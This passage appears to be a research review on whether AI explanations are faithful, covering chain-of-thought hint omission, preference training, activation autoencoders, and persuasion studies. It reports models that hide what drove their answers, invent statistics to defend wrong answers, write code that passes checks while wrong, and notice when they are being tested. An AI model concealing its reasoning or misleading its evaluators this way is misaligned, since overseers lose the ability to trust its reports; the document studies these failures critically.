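The other task gives stronger evidence. The model had to choose a male or female pronoun in a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about the profession. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. Naming the profession instead of writing "person" raised that share by 7.6 points before selection and by 20.9 points after it. Admissions rose by only 7 points.

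The researchers also used the scores for preference training. For each question, the reward model ranked ten responses, and training made the model more likely to write responses like the best one and less likely to write ones like the worst. The researchers counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was present, and the explanation didn't mention it.

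| Training | Unfaithful, algebra | Unfaithful, pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Smaller reward model, with remedy | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Larger reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Larger reward model, with remedy | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Preference training can make explanations less faithful, but it doesn't always. Here, only the larger reward model clearly had this effect, and mainly on the pronoun task.

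The remedy gives the reward model some evidence about where the answer came from. The researchers have the model answer the question again without the forbidden information. If the original answer was correct or stereotypical only with that information, they add a sentence to the original response admitting that it used the information, and the reward model scores the longer text. They add the sentence whether or not the response already contains an admission, so leaving out the admission no longer avoids the penalty.

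This also penalises models for using the information, so part of the improvement may come from models relying on it less rather than reporting it more. The remedy worked much better for pronouns than for algebra. It requires someone to know beforehand which information to remove, so it can't detect an influence that nobody suspects.

Preference training can improve explanations when the score rewards something closer to faithfulness. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) estimated which words in a question influenced a model's answer and which influenced each of five explanations written after it. Training models to prefer the best match over the worst made later explanations match better without lowering accuracy. But the improvement didn't hold when influence was estimated a different way, so the models may partly have learned to score well on one imperfect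 measure.

Zhao and Daumé's *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* tests a more basic requirement, that an explanation should support the answer more than its opposite. In one example, GPT-4 cites a hotel review's positive language both to explain why the review is genuine and to explain why it is fake. Between 62% and 86% of explanations from three other models failed this test, and preference training on the test score made explanations more consistent.

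### Why an influence goes unmentioned

A trace could omit a hint that influenced the answer for three reasons: the model never represented the hint's influence in words, training rewarded leaving it out, or the model had settled on the answer before it began to write. Changing the reward would help most if the reward caused the omission, so it helps to find out which reason applies.

A model computes with numbers, most of which never become text. A slight pull towards No could affect one word choice after another without the model ever representing "I lean towards No" as a reason. If so, the model should fail to report the influence even over many attempts, when asked directly, and when nothing penalises an admission. Naming a hint on request doesn't show that the model can report the hint's influence, since it can read a hint without being able to tell that the hint changed its answer.

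This can't be the whole explanation for hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer, because the model had already put them into words. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also found that models mention hints much more often when they are allowed to write more. They regard many omissions as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, because a trace has to compress a very complicated calculation into a few sentences. In some models, more than half of the traces that fail the hint test are faithful by other measures.

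Calling an explanation incomplete is reasonable when it omits a minor influence, but the explanation in the chemistry example omits the professor's opinion, which changed the answer. Someone who reads only the chemical reasons will look for a mistake in the chemistry and won't expect the answer to change if the professor's name is removed.

Researchers could test whether rewards cause omissions by training two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in whether they penalise admitting what drove the answer, then comparing the copies on questions where the same hint sways both. The experiment by Ferreira and colleagues comes closest to this, but their remedy also changes the penalty for using the information.

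Comparisons between existing models suggest that preference training is not always the main cause. Siegel and colleagues compared 31 models trained to follow instructions with their versions from before that training and found no clear difference in faithfulness. The trained models did better on one set of questions and worse on another, largely because their explanations differed in length. Arcuschin and colleagues also found contradictory pairs in a Llama model without such training, at a rate of 3.25%, compared with 2.09% for a closely related trained model.

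In Young's experiment, the hint that models acknowledged most often involved unauthorized access to the answer key. This suggests that they had not mostly learned to omit influences that make them look bad, though that hint also explicitly told them to use the information. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Using a helpful hint doesn't make the model look bad, but the hint may be easy to leave out because it agrees with an argument the model can make anyway.

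Omissions can also increase when the reward does not depend on the written reasoning. According to Young, Chen's team used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more but mention doing so less than 2% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports another study in which rewarding correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without changing accuracy. Neither reward directly penalised models for admitting what influenced their answers. Training may have strengthened a route from the hint to the answer that bypassed the written reasoning.

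If the model settles on an answer before writing its trace, it should still give the hinted answer when the experimenter keeps the hint but removes the whole trace. Lanham and colleagues removed traces from ordinary questions and found that a model with 175 billion parameters changed its answer less often than one with 13 billion on seven of eight tasks. They suggest that a model relies less on its trace when it can answer without one.

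Two studies give more direct evidence that some biases exist before the trace begins. Arcuschin and colleagues could partly detect a model's lean towards Yes or No in its internal state before the model started to reason. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines how four models weigh sources with reasoning switched on and off. In both settings, the models gave sources with impossible statistics almost the same weight as sources with valid ones, so the written reasoning neither caused this failure nor corrected it.

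If a model settles on its answer before writing the trace, that explains why the trace may have no effect on the answer, but not why it leaves out the hint. A model that had settled on C because of the professor could write, "The professor believes it is C, and I have no better reason." That trace would be faithful, even though removing it wouldn't change the answer. To explain the omission, researchers would still have to find out whether the model could have written that sentence and whether its training had penalised sentences like it.

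## Explanations of a model scored by how well they predict it

Researchers can plant a hint and check whether a model reports it, but they also want to check explanations when they don't know the real cause. One approach is to score an explanation by how well it lets someone predict the model's behavior. This uses usefulness as a measure of truth, because a description that predicts a model well is presumably at least partly right. How much of it is right depends on whether a false description would have predicted the model just as well.

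### Descriptions of neurons

A language model contains many neurons, small units that each produce a number for every word the model reads. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what activates each of about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to ten pieces of text. The description's score was the correlation between these guesses and the neuron's real responses.

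In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. They tested each neuron on new sentences that mentioned what its description covered, and searched for other text that activated it. On average, the neurons responded in 64% of the cases where the descriptions implied they would, and the descriptions covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron described as responding to days of the week didn't respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence. The descriptions were still informative, since they fitted almost nothing when paired with neurons at random.

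An example from the same paper shows how a false description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five of the ten test texts are among those that activate the neuron most, so they all contain "2000". The other five are random, and the error shows up only if one of them contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the false description gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

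Even a correct list of what activates a neuron doesn't show what the neuron does. Huang and colleagues tested this with tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the value of a neuron that supposedly represents years with the value it has when the model reads a different year. If the model used this neuron to keep track of the year, its answer should have changed to match. In tests of this kind, they found little or no effect. Models may spread such information over many neurons, in which case a description could be right about when a neuron responds but wrong about its role.

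### Turning an activation into text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, introduced in May 2026, describes a whole activation rather than one neuron. An activation is the long list of numbers that represents what a model has computed at one layer and one point in a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. The researchers therefore count a description as good if another model can use it to rebuild the activation.

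Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the procedure:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the model, receives h in place of a word and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
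3. The reconstructor, another modified copy, reads only z and produces an estimate of the activation, AR(z).
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the estimate closer to h.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where ‖h − AR(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the two lists. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, as when fitting a curve to data. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

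To report how well the round trip works, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

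The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Two additions keep the descriptions in English. The first is a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads many pieces of text and guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both copies train on these guesses before the reconstruction training begins. The second is a penalty that then limits how far the verbalizer drifts from the style of the guesses.

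### What happened to the truth of the descriptions

The descriptions became more informative during training. In one test, a grader classified texts using only the descriptions, and its accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Performance also improved on the other tests, though some gains were modest.

The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model had read, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but included the false claim that the text mentioned a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Claims that recurred at several points in a text were also more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to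 recurring claims.

The researchers also deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, which suggests that true claims help reconstruction more. But deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims, so some false claims were useful too. The wrong Korean source, for example, still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Both differences were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

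Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that these results reflect closeness rather than truth. If the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording is to the right region of activations, true claims will help most, near misses less and irrelevant claims least, which is the order the deletions produced. Closeness would also explain why training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, since the verbalizer can be rewarded for a near miss.

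Their main objection is that a description can identify an internal state without explaining what that state does. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represents Texas on the way to answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how the model arrived at Texas. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would give both phrases the same score. The evidence that the model used Texas came from earlier work, in which researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California and the model answered "Sacramento".

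Anthropic's researchers also used such independent tests. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response.

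In another case, the model was about to finish a rhyming couplet, and a description of its activation mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". This change is good evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme, which the reconstruction score alone would not have provided.

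### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction rewards true descriptions, training should correct a verbalizer that starts with false ones. Researchers later tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one autoencoder normally and warm-started another on statements Claude had written to be related to each text but entirely false. Claude Opus 4.8 then divided the trained autoencoders' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged how many were plausible, meaning true of the text.

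| Descriptions in the warm start | Variance explained, before → after reconstruction training | Plausible claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false claims eventually reconstructed nearly as well as the normal version, but almost none of its claims became true. Training made the normal version's claims less plausible, even as its reconstructions improved.

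For example, one text was a blog post about exercise that broke off mid-word at "exer". The normal version described it as marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people, and the false-start version described it as a book about designing exercises. Both descriptions were wrong about most details but correctly reported the fragment "exer".

The researchers offer two hypotheses. The first is that a few true details account for most of the score, especially the last words of the text, which Claude usually quoted correctly even when told to write only falsehoods. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final passage of each description, which covers those last words, reached an FVE of 0.67. If this hypothesis is right, some truth does improve reconstruction, but a description needs very little of it to score high.

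The other hypothesis is that the false claims form a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. For example, a verbalizer might describe every text about dogs as being about cats, and every text about cats as being about dogs. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to swap them back and could rebuild the activations perfectly, although every description was false. Actual false claims could follow a less simple pattern, as long as they vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn.

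In two more tests, the researchers added useless text to the warm start. In one, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reconstruction training removed this sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, for instance by comparing a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage.

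Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. A sentence that is the same in every description takes up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another, so training replaces it with something more informative. A false claim that changes with the text can stay because it helps distinguish activations. Training removed the additions about Carthage because they were uninformative, and it would probably have removed true statements that were equally uninformative.

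These experiments used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup for it, and an AI judged the claims. Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Opus 4.6 did far better on truth. About 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were plausible, even though its FVE was only 0.61. The models and judges differ too much for a fair comparison, but better reconstructions evidently don't guarantee more truthful explanations.

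### Useful information and false claims increase together

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the normal training on three open models, including Qwen2.5-7B. As reconstruction improved, an index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects also rose. The correlation between reconstruction and the index ranged from 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model.

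They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Another model, given only the descriptions, picked the text's real continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. An unsupported claim can still be true, but many of the claims were invented. For example, one text stated that the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

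A reader could easily use that description to recognise a continuation about a performer's name, so the test of continuations supports the description's general subject but not any of the three invented names.

Lek and colleagues included a harder test that compares descriptions of two closely related texts. One text might report that Alice lent Bob a book, and the other that Bob lent Alice a book. A description that mentions only a loan doesn't show who lent the book. At the start of training, the judge typically assigned 1.8 to 3 times as much probability to the correct answer when given the right description as when given the description of the other text. This factor soon rose to between 3.3 and 11. The descriptions were conveying more specific information, even as more of their claims became unsupported.

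In these open models, training for usefulness made unsupported claims more common. One possible reason is that it pushed the verbalizer towards specific claims. "The text gives a performer's real name" is unlikely to be wrong but fairly uninformative. A guess at the name will usually be wrong, but may still give the reconstructor information about the name's sound or spelling.

The increase may be avoidable without losing the useful information. Lek and colleagues tried a reward that accounts for the whole range of activations compatible with a description, instead of a single best estimate. For the Gemma model, 61% of claims were unsupported with this reward, compared with 78% in their normal version. Classification accuracy was almost the same, so many of the false claims were evidently not needed for that task.

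### Testing for a code

A code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor might depend, for example, on odd word choices or on the order of the passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the meaning of the text.

But a code can also rely on a description's meaning. "This text is about cats" keeps its meaning when translated into French, so a reconstructor that had learned to read "cats" as "dogs" would still be able to use the translation. Paraphrase tests can show that a description communicates through its ordinary content, but not that the content is true.

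A better test uses a reader that has never trained with the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the original reconstructor's score with that of an independent one. Swapped descriptions will mislead an independent reader that takes "cats" to mean cats. But a reader trained on many pairs of swapped descriptions and real activations can learn the code, so the independent reader has to learn what words mean from a source other than the descriptions being tested.

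*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The first test matched activations from 40 conversations with their descriptions, and the right description beat those from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Then another model altered one claim in each description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original description beat the altered one only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance in a sample of 35 conversations.

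This result fits the view that reconstruction identifies an activation without checking each claim, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true. The test used an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, and Lek and colleagues found that 93% of claims from the one Anthropic released for that model lacked support in the text. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where there is no reason to expect the original to score better. A fairer test would start with confirmed claims.

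### Predicting behaviour from a model's own explanation

Simulatability is a more direct measure of usefulness. It is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what a model will do on other inputs, so no reconstructor is involved. In Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is

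normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is the uplift divided by the largest uplift possible. If the predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without the explanation and 79 with it, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. This means the predictor makes 30% fewer errors with the explanation, counting any new ones the explanation caused.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of real cases from seven datasets, with the cases in each pair differing in at most two features. Each model's explanations removed some of the errors in predicting its answers, from 11.0% to 36.5% depending on the model. This is a real benefit, but most errors remained, and random variation in the models' answers accounts for only some of them. For Qwen3-32B, explanations removed 35.6% of the errors, while a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer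 would have removed 77.8%.

Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the benefit came from a model's knowledge of itself by replacing its explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the Qwen 3 models, the gain was 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with the replacements. Across five model families, replacements kept 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on special access to the model that made the decision.

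The replacement explanations may still have given the right reasons. If most models judge heart disease from chest pain and age, an outsider can guess correctly that another model did too. But because an outsider's explanation can also predict a model's behavior, predictive value alone can't establish that a model was reporting its own process. The evidence for self-knowledge is the remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which was consistent but small.

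Averages can also hide explanations that mislead predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer when they had the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so anyone who had believed the principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

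In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) point out another way an explanation can help readers predict a model without describing it. Suppose a model is good at calculus, and its answers are "explained" with a calculus lesson. A reader who learns calculus from the lesson will predict the model's answers better, although the lesson contains nothing about how the model works. To prevent this, they used questions without objectively correct answers. They also withheld the explanation of the test question itself, so that it couldn't give away the answer, and tested on situations with details absent from the examples. With these safeguards, none of the explanation methods they tried consistently improved predictions compared with giving no explanation. They tested only two small models, now several years old, so the result is better evidence of how hard the test is than of how current models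 would do.

Natural language autoencoders have also done poorly at predicting behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* describes a case in which the model Gemma was given a short piece of code and answered that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused the error.

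In the main experiment, an AI agent had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Descriptions from an autoencoder didn't improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and neither did two other tools for interpreting activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour. But of the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had descriptions that explicitly stated that the feature caused it. A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still leave out the causal relationship needed to predict an edit's effect.

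The autoencoder can still be useful in some settings. Anthropic reports that AI auditors with an autoencoder discovered a model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the data that had created the motivation. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. In these audits, the auditor needed an idea about what to look for and could then test it by questioning the model.

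### When prediction supports a particular claim

As with scientific theories, a correct prediction supports only the claims it depended on, and we can find those by changing one claim at a time and checking whether the prediction changes. In the description of Jonn Hart, replacing "a performer's real name" with "a recipe" would probably affect the choice between ten continuations, while replacing one invented name with another would hardly affect it.

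The reader also has to take the claim in its ordinary sense, or an explanation could score well by working as a code. Someone can also check a claim about the input by reading the input. Claims about a model's internal processing are harder to check, and they are the main reason for building these tools.

Anthropic wants to know, for instance, whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Descriptions of the model's activations indicated this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the descriptions generally mentioned testing less often. We would expect both results if the descriptions were right.

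Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would be the same if the activation represented only that the prompt looked artificial, without any belief about being tested. The results still support the claim that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. To find out whether that something is a suspicion of being tested, researchers would need cases where the two explanations predict different results, such as an artificial-looking prompt that the model has good reason to think came from a real user.

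## Explanations chosen because people find them helpful or convincing

Models also generate explanations of their answers for people, and developers can keep the ones that people respond to best. A good response can mean that readers rate an explanation as helpful, change their minds, or make better decisions, but only better decisions count as uplift.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. Without explanations, a reader accepts three of the right answers and three of the wrong ones, so five of the reader's ten judgements are correct. Persuasive explanations lead the reader to accept all ten answers. This changes four judgements, but five are still correct, so the uplift is zero. More critical explanations instead lead the reader to reject two of the three wrong answers they would have accepted. This changes only two judgements, but seven are now correct, an uplift of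 0.2. A developer who selects explanations by how many judgements they change will keep the persuasive ones.

### Helpful explanations of wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured both ratings and decisions in one experiment. The 125 participants, all high-school graduates, saw hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 per correct judgement. Most knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem.

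One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answers. The other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a short summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Said it helped | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
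| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

A developer who chose explanations by their ratings would pick the one-sided argument, which also led people to accept more wrong answers than any other explanation. If the developer looked instead at how well people decided, the choice would be the two-sided explanation or the full trace, which had the lowest rating.

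Participants rated whether the text helped them understand how R1 had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards without seeing R1's reasoning.

Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of 7 percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations is suggestive, but the 4-point gap between one-sided explanations and none is too small to suggest a difference. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 40.9% for two-sided ones. The figures fit a more modest conclusion,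 that a one-sided explanation makes people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is right.

People who read the full trace judged fewer answers correctly when they said it had helped (56%) than when they said it hadn't (67%). They also accepted more answers when they said it had helped, 87% compared with 36%. With two-sided explanations, people did better when they found the text helpful, judging 64% correctly compared with 51%. Perhaps a rating is a better guide to the truth when the reader has also seen the case against the answer.

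The argument against an answer can be weak. For one integral that R1 solved correctly, the argument only listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. Objections like this may be why people accepted fewer correct answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones.

### More confidence without better judgement

If an explanation raises confidence through its content, an explanation of a different case should not raise it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers. They saw a forecast and the data behind it, guessed how large its error was, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In some cases they also saw an explanation of the forecast, and in others they saw a placebo,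 an explanation written for another week.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. The real explanations raised confidence slightly (p = 0.002), and the placebo raised it almost as much, though that increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The placebo was a fluent text about electricity use, so the experiment doesn't show that every text would have this effect.

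In another test, the researchers changed the recent consumption figures that the forecasting model used, making them too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The judges recognised 30% of the forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. The explanations described how the model had used the altered figures but included no warning that the figures were odd for the season. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a model and still make its mistakes harder to notice. The test involved no people, so it only gives a reason to check whether explanations affect people in the same way.

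### Replies selected for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on selecting text for its power to change minds, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which side to argue, so a model couldn't raise its score by choosing the better-supported one. They measured persuasion as the difference in agreement, on a 100-point scale, between people who had the conversation and people who didn't.

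They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most, which is best of n with persuasion as the score. With two Llama models, this method increased persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Across all the experiments, a language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and in a test sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

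The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it didn't become more persuasive. The number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness much better. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. Selection for persuasion apparently favoured conversations with many claims, and the models made more mistakes in them.

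However, when the researchers trained the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the models' share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points and their persuasiveness hardly changed.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the texts that a simulated audience preferred. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different characters. In one variant, El and Zou also trained the model to predict the characters' comments.

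The simulated audience saw the messages but not the facts behind them. After training with the comments, the model wrote a pitch for a watch case that described it as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80, while the news article gave it as at least 78.

In that variant, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts had also become more popular. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs this 14.0% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods.

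Disinformation in campaign statements rose by about 25% on average when the characters in the audience had biographies, but didn't change on average when they had only demographic details such as age and income. Misleading sales pitches became more common with both audiences.

People took part in only one test of persuasion. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports the claim that training on simulated customers can make text more appealing to real ones, but the training never used real customers' choices. El and Zou point out that real users might know enough to penalise invented details.

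### The dispute over training for approval

Preference training can make a model's explanations less faithful. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether one form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also makes people worse at spotting wrong answers. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied rewards for correct maths answers.)

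In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. The model's reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because the students also tended to rely on a few simple tests.

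| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and a reader wrote that these statistics showed the answer was right. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

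Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the passage task. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the first 482 tokens, about a tenth of a typical passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, that was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

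They then fixed the set-up that used the general reward model. They switched to a newer Llama model, gave both models the full passage, and had the Llama model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying near 50%. When they shortened the passage again for the Llama model and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage mattered. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the Llama model being able to find the answer and how much came from the reward model being able to check it.

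The original team replied that human evaluation realistically involves limited information. That is a fair reason to use a judge who can't check everything, but not to train a model on questions it has no way to answer.

The measurements with people are still valid despite this criticism, since readers did accept more wrong answers from those trained models. But the original passage experiments are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. They show what can happen when the writer can't know the answer and the judge can't check it. The result for programs is more reliable, though the set-up also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and nobody has yet repeated that experiment with repairs. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study either, so we don't know whether the repaired model's remaining errors would fool people more or less often.

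Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. Accuracy rose, and wrong outputs misled people much less than after training for approval. But on the passage questions, the models did not learn to explain their answers, and people generally found the arguments unconvincing and chose "not sure".

### When a human score rewards truth

Helpfulness ratings are the weakest guide, since people gave the highest ones to the explanations that led them to accept the most wrong answers. Selecting for persuasiveness can still favour right answers, because people in every group Palod and colleagues tested accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers would raise the share of right ones from 50% to about 56% with one-sided arguments, and to 59% with two-sided ones. But selecting the explanations that get the most answers accepted would favour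 the one-sided arguments.

Writers trying to persuade should benefit more from telling the truth when readers can check their claims and have a reason to do so, because a false claim could then lose them support. The repaired passage experiment fits this idea, but its judge was a reward model, and several things changed at once. None of these experiments gave people better ways to check claims while keeping everything else the same.

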